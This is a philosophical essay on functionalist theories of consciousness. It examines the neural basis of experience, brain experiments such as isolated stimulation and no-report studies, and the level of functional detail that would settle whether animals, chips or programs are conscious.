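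On this version, the four-step argument works as its supporters intended. Researchers start without knowing the role, look for it, and have found the basis if they describe it correctly. The argument therefore depends entirely on that description. If the theory includes every detail of human psychology, it may exclude creatures that are only roughly like us, which Block calls chauvinism. If it departs too far from common sense, critics will say that it no longer describes pain. Clark, who leaves it to neuroscience to find the functions, is closer to psychofunctionalism than to Lewis.

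### Type-A and type-B materialism

Whether we learn the role from a word or from experiments also affects what remains to be explained. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers divides materialists into two types. Type-A materialists hold that once we have explained what the brain does, including how it discriminates, integrates information and produces reports, there is no further question about consciousness. Analytic functionalism is a type-A view. Type-B materialists accept that the concept of experience differs from any concept of a function, but hold that experience is identical to some physical or functional property, an identity we can only discover by observation. Chalmers puts Clark in this group. Psychofunctionalists about consciousness will usually be type-B too, since nobody can work out from the word "conscious" which role psychologists will find.

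Type-A materialists have the easiest way to remove the question of constitution. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argues that having pain and feeling pain are the same, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. He agrees that however much theory you know, you have to try Vegemite to know what it tastes like, but says that trying it gives you abilities rather than information. You can then recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

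Chalmers replies that type-A materialists need a strong argument for such a counterintuitive view but usually just assume it. Daniel Dennett claims that if we subtract the functions, nothing is left. Chalmers answers with an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. If you subtract the hue from a colour, perhaps nothing significant is left, but colours also have brightness and saturation, so colour isn't just hue. Similarly, experience might require certain functions without consisting in them. This seems right, but it shows only that Dennett's claim wouldn't rule out there being something more to experience, not that there is something more.

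Chalmers argues that the identity type-B materialists propose between consciousness and a physical or functional state is unlike other identities in science. A gene is roughly whatever encodes and transmits hereditary characteristics, so anyone who understands the word "gene" and knows what DNA does can work out that DNA contains genes. But nobody can work out from the concept of consciousness and the facts about neurons that a certain process is conscious. Type-B materialists therefore have to assume the identity as basic, and Chalmers says the only other such links in nature are fundamental laws. Clark objects that asking why experience "arises from" a function already treats them as two things. Chalmers answers that we can ask why certain physical systems are conscious without assuming that.

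Some philosophers, including David Papineau, think identities are not the kind of thing one explains. Even if Chalmers is right, his objection doesn't show that the identity is false. A type-B functionalist can still say that G is consciousness and that researchers who find G have found the basis of consciousness. But on Chalmers's view, they can't claim that this explains why there is any experience at all.

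### Organisation and experience joined by a law

Chalmers's own position keeps much of functionalism without the identity. He proposed a principle of organisational invariance, according to which two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kinds of experience. He supports it with thought experiments about replacing neurons with artificial parts, and he regards it as a law of nature. If C is being conscious and F is having the organisation of a conscious human, we can write the two positions as follows:

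$$\text{identity:}\quad C = F \qquad\qquad \text{law:}\quad \Box_N\,\forall x\,(Fx \rightarrow Cx)$$

The symbol $\Box_N$ means "in every case that the laws of nature allow". The identity implies the statement on the right, but that statement doesn't imply the identity. The arrow in the statement runs only from organisation to consciousness, so creatures with a different organisation might also be conscious.

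On Chalmers's view, step 1 of the argument and its conclusion are therefore false, because consciousness also requires the law. But he still holds that no system that could exist in nature has F without being conscious. If a functionalist and a follower of Chalmers agree on how much detail F includes, they will agree about every robot with a human's functional organisation.

In Newton's theory, an object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to push, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The two have matched in every test so far, though nothing in the theory explains why. An engineer who weighs a load to find out how hard it will be to move has no reason to distinguish them, but Einstein took the match as a clue to a better theory of gravity. Similarly, the distinction between correlates and constitution matters to someone who wants to know why any system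 is conscious, but not to someone who wants to know which systems are.

The table below shows what status a correct functional correlate has under each version. An analytic functionalist or a psychofunctionalist could also be a realiser functionalist, as Lewis was, but the table assumes that they identify consciousness with the role.

| Version | What being conscious consists in | What a correct functional correlate is | Does the four-step argument work? |
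|---|---|---|---|
| Role functionalism | Having some state that plays the role | The basis | Yes |
| Realiser functionalism | Being in the state that fills the role in one's population | A description that picks out the state, which in humans is neural | Not for the state, though perhaps for what all conscious beings share |
| Analytic functionalism | Playing the role that mental words describe | Something we already knew tacitly | Yes, but the experiments add nothing about the role |
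| Psychofunctionalism | Playing the role that scientific psychology describes | The basis | Yes, if the psychology is correct |
| Lawful functionalism | Something that organisation guarantees by law | A guarantee of experience, but not the basis | No |

### Studying the mapping without the metaphysics

If an identity and a law lead to the same judgements about every possible robot, researchers may not need to choose between them. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They separate the constitutive question of what consciousness is from the mapping problem of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences, and claim that people can study the mapping problem together whatever they think about the constitutive question. Physicalists, property dualists and panpsychists all need to know which organisation goes with which experience,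 though they may explain the mapping differently. A physicalist may think that it holds because experience is a physical process, a property dualist because of laws, and a panpsychist because tiny experiences combine when matter has the right organisation.

The approach assumes only that experience depends in a regular, discoverable way on properties of a system that we can examine. Chandaria and colleagues set aside views that deny this, such as dualism without laws connecting mind and body, or the view that the connection exists but human minds can't grasp it. They claim only that nobody could assess a machine for consciousness if one of these views were true, not that the views are false.

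They also exclude epiphenomenalism, arguing that experiences with no effects would leave no evidence. But they include property dualism, and many property dualists think that physical causes are enough to explain everything people do and say, including their reports of experience. These property dualists have no better evidence than epiphenomenalists. Admitting both views would be more consistent, because an epiphenomenalist can also suppose that laws make reports match experiences.

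Lewis's theory fits the approach less easily than dualism does. On his view, two creatures could have the same organisation and yet only one be in pain, if they belonged to different populations. Chandaria and colleagues count a system's environment among the properties that can be examined, and perhaps its population could count too, but then the mapping wouldn't start from the system's organisation alone. An analytic functionalist could join the project but would expect to find part of the mapping by thinking about what mental words mean.

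The neutrality does seem genuine for type-B materialists and followers of Chalmers. They can run the same experiments and draw the same conclusions about every system, so this work doesn't depend on whether the mapping is an identity or a law. But both groups still need to distinguish a correlate from what experience really depends on when they work out the mapping. The physicists who studied only helium could have claimed that temperature is mean square speed, or proposed a law connecting mean square speed to a separate property called temperature, and either claim would have been wrong about argon.

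The same mistake is possible with consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues describe Block's recent warning that human consciousness goes along with both certain functional roles and certain biological realisers, and that we don't know whether it depends on the roles, the realisers or both. Block's suggestion that biology may be necessary differs from Lewis's realiser functionalism, which allows anything to fill the role. Block's suggestion would be as much a problem for a dualist looking for the right law as for a psychofunctionalist looking for the right identity. Once Chandaria and colleagues set the metaphysics aside, their remaining question is how detailed a description of a system must be to fix its experience.

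## Does functionalism tell us which brain activity is part of the basis?

Researchers have to know which brain activity to describe before they can decide how much detail the description needs. This is Miller's question about which correlates belong to the basis and which only precede or follow it. Functionalists should be more cautious than others about excluding the activity that follows, because they hold that a mental state is partly defined by its effects, and some of that activity may therefore belong to the basis.

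### Miller's tower of blocks

Researchers who study binocular rivalry have found activity in many parts of the brain that changes with the experience. Chalmers's requirement that a correlate be minimal seems to suggest that they can narrow it down by starting with everything that accompanies the experience and removing whatever turns out to be unnecessary.

Miller compares this method to the game Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a wooden tower until it collapses. While the tower stands, a person has a particular experience, such as seeing a face. Each block is a brain activity that accompanies that experience. Miller assumes that researchers have already discarded activity that matches the experience only loosely, and activity that clearly comes before or after it, judging by timing or known function. Of the remaining blocks, the bottom third are prerequisites of the experience,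 the middle third constitute it, and the top third are its consequences, but the researchers can't see which blocks are which.

The researchers silence one activity at a time. Miller imagines a precise, reversible way of doing this that would leave the brain's architecture intact. The closest existing technique is optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them on or off. If the experience continues, the researchers keep that activity silenced and try another. When they can't silence any more without losing the experience, the remaining activities are a minimal sufficient set.

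This set may include activity that isn't part of the basis. Suppose the researchers remove five prerequisites without effect, but the tower falls when they remove a sixth. The sixth supplied input that the basis needed, so it stays in the set even though the experience doesn't consist in it. The set may also leave out part of the basis. The researchers might remove five blocks from the middle third and find that the experience continues, because the others are enough. Miller thinks such redundancy is highly probable within a single brain region. If hundreds of thousands of neurons constitute an experience, it's unlikely that every one of them has to be active.

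If six people are carrying a piano that four could carry, any two can let go without the piano falling, even though both were helping to carry it. Which four make up the "minimal set" depends only on who lets go first, and Miller notes that the order of removal may also matter in the brain.

### What isolated stimulation would add

Stimulating the brain doesn't solve the problem by itself. If an experience appears when researchers stimulate an area, the area may constitute the experience, or it may have activated another area that does. In 2007 Miller saw no combination of recording, silencing and stimulating that would help, but by 2014 he thought one might solve part of the problem.

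In this experiment, which Miller calls isolated stimulation, researchers silence every activity that correlates with the particular experience but leave alone whatever keeps the person conscious in general. They then reactivate and stimulate the silenced activities step by step. A prerequisite can no longer produce the experience by passing a signal on, because the activity it normally feeds is silent. If the experience appears, he thinks it is reasonable to conclude that the stimulated activity constitutes it. The table below shows what he would expect from four kinds of activity.

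| Kind of activity | Silence it and leave the rest running | Stimulate it and silence the other correlates |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite that the basis relies on | The experience stops | No experience |
| Constituent that the brain can't do without | The experience stops | The experience appears, perhaps only with other constituents active |
| Redundant constituent | The experience continues | The experience may or may not appear |
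| Consequence | The experience continues | No experience |

Stimulating brain activity in isolation separates prerequisites from indispensable constituents, which silencing alone can't do. But a redundant constituent that is too weak to produce the experience by itself gives the same results as a consequence of the experience. Adding either one to a set of activity that already produces the experience changes nothing, so that test can't distinguish them. Several sets may also each be able to produce the experience alone, even though all of them normally contribute to it. Miller concludes that researchers could identify some of the constitutive activity but not its boundaries.

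The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that the boundaries of the basis don't matter. If silencing a redundant activity never changes the experience, then including it in the basis is a "difference-without-a-difference" and can't help explain anything. Miller replies that it would still matter to the science of consciousness, because researchers would want to know whether there is any redundancy, why the brain has it, and whether it depends on the number of neurons or their location. He adds that their main aim now is to identify the constitutive activity, which includes redundant constituents.

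A role functionalist can agree with both of them. If an experience consists in having some state with the right role, it doesn't matter to the experience which neurons fill the role, so a functionalist would expect several sufficient sets. Miller's question is then still a good question about how human brains realise the role. But Hohwy's conclusion doesn't quite follow for a functionalist. Redundant neurons may change what a state would do under disturbance even when they don't change what it is doing now, just as six people carrying a piano are less likely than four to drop it if someone stumbles. Whether that difference matters depends on how finely we describe the role.

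### Effects that belong to the role

When a driver brakes, she presses a pedal, the pads grip the discs, the car slows, and the brakes may squeal. The pads' movement is part of braking even though it follows the pedal press, since pressing a disconnected pedal isn't braking. The squeal also follows the pedal press, but it isn't part of braking, since a car can brake without it. We can tell these effects apart only because we already know what brakes do.

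Neuroscientists have to sort the effects of a visual response without that knowledge. De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, divide the correlates that experiments find into prerequisites, substrates and consequences. The consequences may include shifting attention, preparing a response and forming memories. These may be useful to the organism, they say, but the experience would be the same without them.

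Dennett would put much of this activity in the basis. *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* argues that the availability of information throughout the brain is consciousness, rather than a cause of it. Dennett compares this to fame. Nobody first becomes famous and then, as a result, becomes known to many people. On his view, the uptake of a visual signal by memory, speech and planning is like the grip of the pads, while de Graaf and Sack treat it like the squeal. Both sides agree that this uptake comes later, so timing can't settle the disagreement. A functionalist should therefore object to Miller's first step if it discards activity merely for being late.

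In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) agrees that global workspace theory suits functionalists. For those he calls physicalists, consciousness is the biological phenomenon that makes global availability possible.

### Core and total realisers

In 1981 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker drew a distinction that helps functionalists here. The core realiser of a mental state is the state that occupies its functional role. In the standard simplified example, the core realiser of pain is the firing of C-fibres. The total realiser is the core realiser plus everything else it needs to have the causes and effects of pain. A depressed pedal is like the core realiser of braking, and the total realiser also includes the working brakes attached to it.

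Chalmers and Block (2005) each adapted the distinction to correlates. Block, quoted in Phillips's *In defense of a distinction*, defines the total correlate of a conscious state as what is sufficient for it by itself, and the core correlate as the part of the total correlate that distinguishes that state from other conscious states. When someone stops seeing a face and starts seeing a house, the core correlate changes, but the rest, which Block calls the enabling conditions, can stay the same.

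For a role functionalist, the rest of the brain does more than sustain the core correlate, though the term "enabling conditions" suggests otherwise. A laboratory might one day keep a piece of temporal cortex alive in a dish with oxygen and nutrients, and perhaps the signals that normally come from the brainstem to keep the cortex aroused, and reproduce exactly the activity that accompanies seeing a face. On this view, the tissue still wouldn't be seeing a face, because nothing would be using its activity to recognise, remember or act. The laboratory could supply those uses only by attaching systems that do much of what the rest of a brain does.

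Lewis's functionalism doesn't so quickly rule out that the tissue in the dish feels something. His madman is in pain even though his state lacks the usual effects, so the tissue's lack of those effects doesn't show that it feels nothing. Lewis would need another reason to deny that the tissue feels anything, perhaps that a piece of cortex isn't a member of any population that feels pain or sees faces.

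The distinction also affects what isolated stimulation could show. Miller notes that the constitutive activity might work properly only if it stays connected to other active areas, in which case the experiment might fail to separate constituents from mere support. For a role functionalist, this dependence is normal, because a state needs connections to have its effects. Miller's researchers also rely on the person's report to learn that the experience has returned, so the systems that produce reports have to be running. The experiment could at best find the core realiser, and the researchers might easily mistake it for the whole basis.

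### An experiment with and without reports

Most experiments on conscious vision compare trials in which people say they saw something with trials in which they say they didn't. People who saw something may also think about it, remember it and prepare an answer, so the brain activity for these processes gets mixed up with the activity for seeing. No-report experiments are meant to remove some of this mixing by showing people the same kinds of image without asking about them. Researchers instead infer what people saw from something else, such as involuntary eye movements or the strength of the image. If a difference between seen and unseen images disappears when nobody has to report, researchers usually conclude that it reflected later processing.

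*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with 29 epilepsy patients. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures, which allowed much more precise recordings than electrodes on the scalp. The patients looked at faces so faint that they saw them only some of the time.

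In the first part, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face, and the researchers trained a computer program to tell seen from unseen faces using fast electrical activity in each region. In the second part, patients waited before answering, and the program could still predict their answers from every region studied. In the third part, they didn't answer at all. The researchers showed faces at two strengths close to the threshold of visibility and assumed that patients would see the stronger ones more often. The program could tell the two strengths apart only from activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, and did no better than chance with the parietal and frontal cortex.

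Stockart and colleagues conclude that the ventral activity isn't a by-product of reporting, which seems right. The case against the frontal and parietal cortex is weaker, because nobody knows which faces the patients saw in the third part of the study. Stronger and weaker faces also differ physically, and the visual cortex may respond to that difference whether or not the person sees the face. The electrodes were placed for medical reasons, so they left parts of the brain unsampled.

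Even a perfect version of the experiment would remove only the report. A person who sees a face without being asked about it could still have mentioned it, avoided it or remembered it later. Functionalists who think consciousness requires only that information be accessible for such uses needn't expect the frontal cortex to do anything in particular on a given trial. Those who think the information must actually be accessed, as global workspace theorists do when they require it to be broadcast, should expect some sign of that access even without a report. The same result may therefore count against one functionalist theory but not against another.

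### Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), imagine an experiment that removes access as well. Surgeons isolate the areas of a patient's brain that process colour. These areas still receive their normal input and respond as before, but they can't send signals to the areas responsible for attention, language and decisions. When the patient looks at a red apple, she recognises it but says that she sees no colour. If that shade of red used to excite her, it no longer does, because the colour areas would have to affect the rest of her brain to excite her.

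Some theorists hold that a certain kind of activity in the visual areas is enough for conscious experience. Cohen and Dennett argue that these theorists would have to say the patient experiences red without realising it, and that nothing she says or does could prove them wrong. Cohen and Dennett conclude that theories separating experience from function can never be confirmed or refuted, and so lie outside science.

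Cohen and Dennett also ask what would happen if someone connected a loudspeaker to the isolated areas. It would produce no reports of colour, because a loudspeaker can't choose a thought or find words for it. A device that could do these things probably would produce reports. They say these reports wouldn't reveal an experience that the colour areas had been having all along, because the device would have connected the areas to the functions that consciousness requires.

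Cohen and Dennett think a person can be conscious without any outward behaviour. They describe a patient who is fully conscious but so paralysed that she can't even move her eyes. She can still attend to what she hears and hold some of it in memory, and she could act on it if she weren't paralysed. They think these functions are enough for consciousness.

The isolated colour area is very like the tissue in the dish, and a role functionalist will agree that it has no experience of red. But the argument about testing doesn't prove that it has none. Astronomers believe there are galaxies too far away for anyone ever to observe, because theories they have tested nearby imply it. In the same way, someone might test a theory of visual consciousness on ordinary people and then apply it to the isolated area. But in ordinary people, activity in visual areas and access to it usually go together, so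 the theory's success with them wouldn't show which of the two mattered. Cohen and Dennett are right that we would have no good evidence of experience in the isolated area, but this is also consistent with its having experience that we never find out about.

### Block's reply

Block's own argument starts from experiments in which George Sperling briefly showed people 9 to 12 letters. They could name only some of them, but if a signal immediately afterwards told them which part of the display to report, they could name all the letters in that part. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), Block argues that they were conscious of more letters than they could report or think about. Cohen and Dennett answer that the brain stored the other letters unconsciously until the signal arrived, and that when experimenters replace some of the letters with letter-like shapes, people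 still claim to have seen only letters. Block objects that his critics have to assume a peculiar, generic kind of conscious representation, in which people see that there are letters without seeing which letters they are.

The blog post *The Overflow Cup Runneth Over* notes that Block says his argument doesn't depend on inaccessible consciousness. Each of Sperling's letters was accessible, since the signal could have picked it out, but people couldn't access all of them at once. Phillips similarly defends Block by arguing that the idea of an experience that couldn't possibly influence behaviour is much stronger than the idea of an experience without cognitive access. So the perfect experiment doesn't refute the overflow argument, but it does bear on Block's further suggestion that a certain kind of processing within the visual areas is enough for experience, because that processing might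 continue after the surgery.

A functionalist could accept Block's account of Sperling's experiment. If the role of a conscious state is to be available for use, the states representing the unreported letters may have had that role too. Block's evidence would then count against functionalists who require actual access, but not against functionalism in general.

In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues propose a compromise in which an experience requires both content organised so that it could feel like something and access to that content, and neither is consciousness by itself. Phillips complains that this makes Block's view false by definition. He has a point, since calling access necessary doesn't show that experience never occurs without it. The proposal also isn't functionalist, because Mudrik and colleagues allow that an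 artificial system might have access to its own states and feel nothing.

### The prefrontal cortex in 2025 and 2026

Much of the argument about access is now about the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, because many theorists think access depends on it. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) summarise the no-report experiments as evidence for both sides. When people don't have to report, prefrontal activity falls a great deal, while activity in sensory areas hardly changes. But in most of these studies, activity in some smaller prefrontal areas, such as the inferior frontal cortex, still tracks what people see. These results count against theories on which conscious information has to spread very widely, but they don't show that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary.

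Recordings from inside the brain haven't settled which activity is part of the basis. Stockart and colleagues describe two studies, with six and nine patients, in which people had to wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare an answer. Prefrontal activity was still stronger when they saw a faint pattern than when they missed it. In the second study the responses began at two distinct times, and the researchers suggested that the earlier ones might belong to the experience and the later ones to what people did with it. Stockart and colleagues advise caution because the delay kept people from preparing a movement but not from thinking about what they had seen. They report no consensus on whether the correlates of consciousness include prefrontal areas.

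*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, describes results from the Cogitate project, which tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory. Researchers could tell an object's category from prefrontal activity whatever the task, but not which individual object it was. They also failed to find the burst of activity that workspace theorists had predicted when an image disappeared. People see particular faces, so if the prefrontal cortex doesn't receive that detail, access to it must happen somewhere else. But the recordings may have missed that detail.

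Block (2020) proposes a test using binocular rivalry. If the prefrontal cortex held the contents of experience, the two competing contents would strengthen and weaken there during rivalry. Prefrontal activity should then differ between a switch during rivalry and a switch caused by an experimenter changing the image. Block argues that a failure to find this difference in the cognitive areas of the prefrontal cortex counts against cognitive theories of conscious contents. But it would count only against theories that place the contents there. A functionalist might place them in the visual cortex and require only that other areas be able to use them.

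Even if functionalists learned that activity in the inferior frontal cortex always tracks what people see, they would still need to find out what the region does. If it holds part of the content of the experience, it may belong to the core realiser. If it makes visual information available to memory and planning, it may belong to the total realiser. If it only registers that something has changed, it may be outside the basis, even though its activity matches the person's experience just as closely.

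## Does functionalism fix the level of detail that matters?

Functionalists hold that consciousness consists in functional organisation of some kind, but they can disagree about how detailed a description of that organisation has to be. A neuroscientist who has found the core realiser of seeing a face could write that it makes information about the face available to speech and memory, or she could record how each neuron affects every other from one millisecond to the next. Both would be descriptions of functional organisation, but many machines could fit the first, while perhaps only a living brain could fit the second.

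### Coarse-graining

Grain is the level of detail of a description, and coarse-graining means redescribing a system so that many detailed states count as one. For example, four bulbs that can each be on or off have sixteen possible states. If we record only how many bulbs are on, there are five possible states, and the six detailed states with exactly two bulbs on count as one.

We can write a coarse-graining as a function $g$ from a set $S$ of detailed states to a smaller set $T$. The function is many-to-one, and two states are equivalent when it sends them to the same member of $T$:

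$$g: S \to T, \qquad s \sim s' \ \text{ if and only if } \ g(s) = g(s')$$

Mathematicians call a group of equivalent states an equivalence class. In the studio, the five classes have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members. If the photographer notes only whether the studio is dark or lit, there are two classes, with 1 and 15 members. Each of the five classes lies wholly inside one of these two, so "dark or lit" is a coarser description than the number of lit bulbs.

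Chandaria and colleagues treat descriptions of brains and computers in the same way, building on the neuroscientist David Marr. Their example is sorting a list of names. Different makes of computer, or a person with index cards, can follow the same sorting method, and several methods can produce the same sorted list. "Sorts the list" is therefore a coarser description than "sorts it by this method", which is coarser than a description of the machinery.

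To describe functional organisation, a member of $S$ must include how the system would respond to inputs it never receives, as well as its state at a given moment. Otherwise, even Block's bucket of water would realise a machine.

Any coarse description can be realised in many ways because it leaves out details. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this is no evidence that consciousness can occur in any material. For example, a brain and a bag of flour both fit the description "something weighing over a kilogram", but this gives us no reason to think that flour is conscious.

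### The critical grain

Suppose the photographer needs at least two bulbs on to take a picture. Whether she has enough light supervenes on the number of bulbs, because two states with the same number never differ in this respect. In general, a property $C$ supervenes on the description $g$ when

$$g(s) = g(s') \ \Rightarrow\ C(s) = C(s'), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad C(s) = c(g(s)) \ \text{ for some function } c$$

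Here $c$ is the rule that two or more bulbs are enough. "Dark or lit" is too coarse a description for the photographer's purpose because it doesn't distinguish one bulb from two. A list of which bulbs are on gives more detail than the photographer needs.

Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level for consciousness as the coarsest level that still keeps the structure relevant to consciousness. At any coarser level, two systems with the same description might differ in consciousness. Finer levels add only differences that don't matter to consciousness.

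Taken literally, "coarsest" picks out the wrong description. The photographer could sort the states of her studio into those with enough light and those without. This description has only two classes and is always right about the light, but it can't help her find out whether there is enough. Similarly, the coarsest description that keeps every difference in whether a system is conscious just divides systems into conscious and unconscious. The definition is useful only if we start with a list of descriptions that don't mention consciousness and look for the coarsest one that keeps all those differences.

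### Five levels

Chandaria and colleagues list five levels, shown in the table below from coarse to fine, each with an example of a theory they place there. One example comes from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist and co-author of the framework, who links consciousness to the brain's regulation of a living body.

| Level | What the description covers | A theory at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourism, on which being conscious is a matter of behaving in certain ways |
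| 2. Computational | The methods by which the system turns inputs into outputs | Global workspace theory, on its usual reading |
| 3. Intrinsic causal structure | How the system's physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory |
| 4. Organismic | How the system keeps itself going, regulates itself and senses its own condition | Seth's theory |
| 5. Organism and environment | The two-way interaction between the organism and its surroundings | Enactivism, on which experience consists partly in that interaction |

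There is no mathematical reason to choose five levels. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that we could always insert another description between two others, and that there might as well be ten levels or a hundred. They include a level only if, according to some serious theory, consciousness depends on properties at that grain, and only if those properties can't be described at the next coarser level. Five levels currently pass this test, and they would add another if a new theory needed it.

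This is a sensible way to organise a debate, but the list includes only levels that theorists have proposed. If consciousness depends on a level of detail that no theorist has thought of, the list omits it.

The five levels differ in scope as well as resolution. Moving from level 5 to level 4 leaves out the surroundings, and moving from level 4 to level 3 leaves out what the causal structure does for the organism. These steps narrow what the description covers without necessarily making it coarser.

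Recurrent processing theory can be understood at two levels of detail. It links conscious vision to signals that travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. A large enough network in which signals only travel forwards can mimic the same method of processing. That network should count as conscious if consciousness depends on the method, but not if it depends on physical parts constraining each other in both directions.

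### One workspace at four grains

Imagine that a woman in an experiment sees a word, a number and a shape appear together on a screen, too briefly for her to take in all three. She notices one of them and can then use it however the experimenter asks, whether by saying it, writing it down, comparing it with the next item or remembering it for a minute. Suppose that global workspace theory is roughly right about what her brain is doing. We can describe that activity in four degrees of detail, which correspond to the first four levels.

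- G1 covers input and output only, meaning which responses she would give to which items and requests.
- G2 adds a limited store. The three items compete for a place in it, and the brain broadcasts the winner to separate systems for speaking, writing, comparing and remembering.
- G3 adds the causal pattern at the level of neurons. It specifies which neurons excite or inhibit which others, and includes the sudden burst of mutual activation, called ignition, that spreads the winning item across the cortex.
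- G4 adds the metabolic and chemical functions of those neurons, such as how they obtain energy, release and take up transmitters, and help regulate the body that keeps them alive.

Each description includes the ones before it, so a system that fits G4 also fits G3, G2 and G1.

A programmer could write a short program that fits G1 and G2. Three routines each receive one item and give it a strength. The program copies the strongest item into a store with room for one, and four other routines read the store and do what the experimenter asks. On an ordinary computer this program doesn't fit G3, because the processor moves data to and from memory on a fixed schedule, and no parts handling the word inhibit parts handling the number.

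Two other systems fall between these cases. One is a table that lists every combination of items and requests with the right response beside it. It fits G1 but has no competition or broadcast. The other is an imaginary chip with an electronic part for each of the woman's neurons. The parts are connected and affect one another as the neurons do. The chip fits G3, but it runs on mains power and has no metabolism.

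| System | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron-by-neuron chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Short program | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Look-up table | Yes | No | No | No |

G1 here covers only what the woman does in this experiment. A description of everything she could do would still cover only inputs and outputs, but the short program wouldn't satisfy it. The grain of a description is therefore separate from its scope, or how much of the system it covers.

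All four descriptions fit healthy humans who are awake. A functionalist might identify being conscious with fitting any one of them, or divide their confidence among the four, without giving up functionalism. Functionalists who chose different descriptions would disagree about whether the program and the chip are conscious.

### Being conscious and being conscious like us

Being conscious at all may depend on a coarser level of detail than having exactly human experience does. Let $E$ be the function that assigns each system its experience, including "none" for systems without any, and let $C$ be the function that assigns each system "conscious" or "not conscious". A system's experience determines whether it's conscious, so $C$ supervenes on $E$, and any description that fixes $E$ also fixes $C$. A description that fixes $C$ may still leave $E$ open.

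People who lack one of the three usual types of cone cell in the eye see fewer differences between colours. A description that leaves out cone cells will miss something about human experience, but nobody concludes that a conscious being must have three types of cone, or any eyes at all. Similarly, finding that a small change in the timing of neural signals alters how a face looks would show that the grain for $E$ is fine enough to include timing, but not that a system without such timing has no experience.

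Many functionalist principles concern $E$. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, for example, covers only systems with the same fine-grained organisation, so it implies nothing about the short program. Someone could accept the principle and still think the program has a faint experience, or none.

Chandaria and colleagues are mainly interested in whether a system has any experience with content, and they would count a single feeling of things going well or badly. But their claim that two systems equivalent at the critical level don't "differ in consciousness" could mean that both are conscious or that both have the same experience. A theorist who chooses a fine grain because it matches the richness of human experience may be addressing what an insect or a machine experiences when the question is whether it experiences anything.

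Some theorists separate the structure of an experience from its quality. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) describes the hypothesis that functional structure fixes how experiences resemble and differ from each other but not which experiences they are. Orange would look more like red than like green to anyone with the right functional organisation, but something else, perhaps biology, would determine whether ripe tomatoes look to them the way they look to us. On this view, functionalism would be true of the structure of experience but false of its quality, however finely we specify the functional organisation.

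### Too many minds or too few

Philosophers noticed early on that functionalists have trouble choosing the right level of detail. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argued that functionalists who avoid chauvinism (counting too few things as having minds) tend to fall into liberalism (counting too many). His example of an army of people operating a robot body was meant to illustrate liberalism. A more detailed description doesn't obviously help, because each person could do the job of one neuron.

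Block found the same problem with inputs and outputs. If a theory describes them as nerve impulses, it implies that a creature without nerves can't have a mind. If it describes them abstractly, it may imply that the Bolivian economy in his thought experiment has one. He doubted that any description in between would avoid both problems.

Choosing G2 risks liberalism, since the short program fits it, and insisting on G4 risks chauvinism towards creatures with a different chemistry. But we can't know that these are faults without already knowing whether the program and the creatures are conscious. Most people are confident that the program isn't. Fewer would be confident about the chip, so the charge of chauvinism or liberalism has much less force there.

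In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale criticised a standard reason for choosing a coarse grain. Functionalists had argued that humans and octopuses can share a mental state such as hunger although their brains are very different, so the state can't be a type of brain state. Bechtel and Mundale replied that this argument compares minds coarsely and brains finely. An octopus's hunger is probably different from ours in detail, since it leads the animal to look for different food in different ways. Neuroscientists, meanwhile, often group brain areas in different species together despite their differences. If we use the same grain for minds and brains, the mismatch may disappear.

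I think Bechtel and Mundale are right about the argument from octopuses, but their point doesn't support any particular level of detail. We could still say that humans and octopuses share a coarse mental state and a coarse brain state, or that they share neither.

### The specificity problem

Scientists who study consciousness have the same difficulty when they apply their theories to animals and machines. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, argues that most theories are hard to apply to non-human systems because these systems are unlikely to have exactly our architecture. He calls this the specificity problem.

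SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about Shevlin's paper, uses global workspace theory to illustrate the problem. How simple can a workspace be and still be enough for consciousness? Does it have to coordinate memories of particular events, or support planning and self-awareness? Human workspaces do all this, and the short program does none of it. The general idea of a limited store with competition and broadcast doesn't specify whether these abilities are essential.

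All these questions arise within G2, so choosing G2 doesn't answer them. In the studio, someone could establish that only the number of bulbs matters without learning how many are enough. In the equation $C(s) = c(g(s))$, the critical grain gives us $g$, but we still need $c$. Chandaria and colleagues similarly write that choosing a level doesn't dissolve the specificity problem. They suggest treating each further requirement, such as limited capacity, as an explicit constraint on a level. This makes a theorist's choices visible but doesn't help decide which constraints to adopt.

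The choices matter a great deal outside our species. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology, points out that properties that always occur together in fully conscious humans may be found in very different ranges of animals. Shevlin proposes combining theories with Birch's "theory-light" approach, in which researchers look for consciousness in animals without relying on a complete theory. Shevlin claims only that this may provide insight into otherwise intractable cases.

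### Very small networks

We can also see how much a theory leaves out by looking for the smallest system that fits it. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, claim that for each model they discuss, some tiny neural network meets the model's conditions without being conscious.

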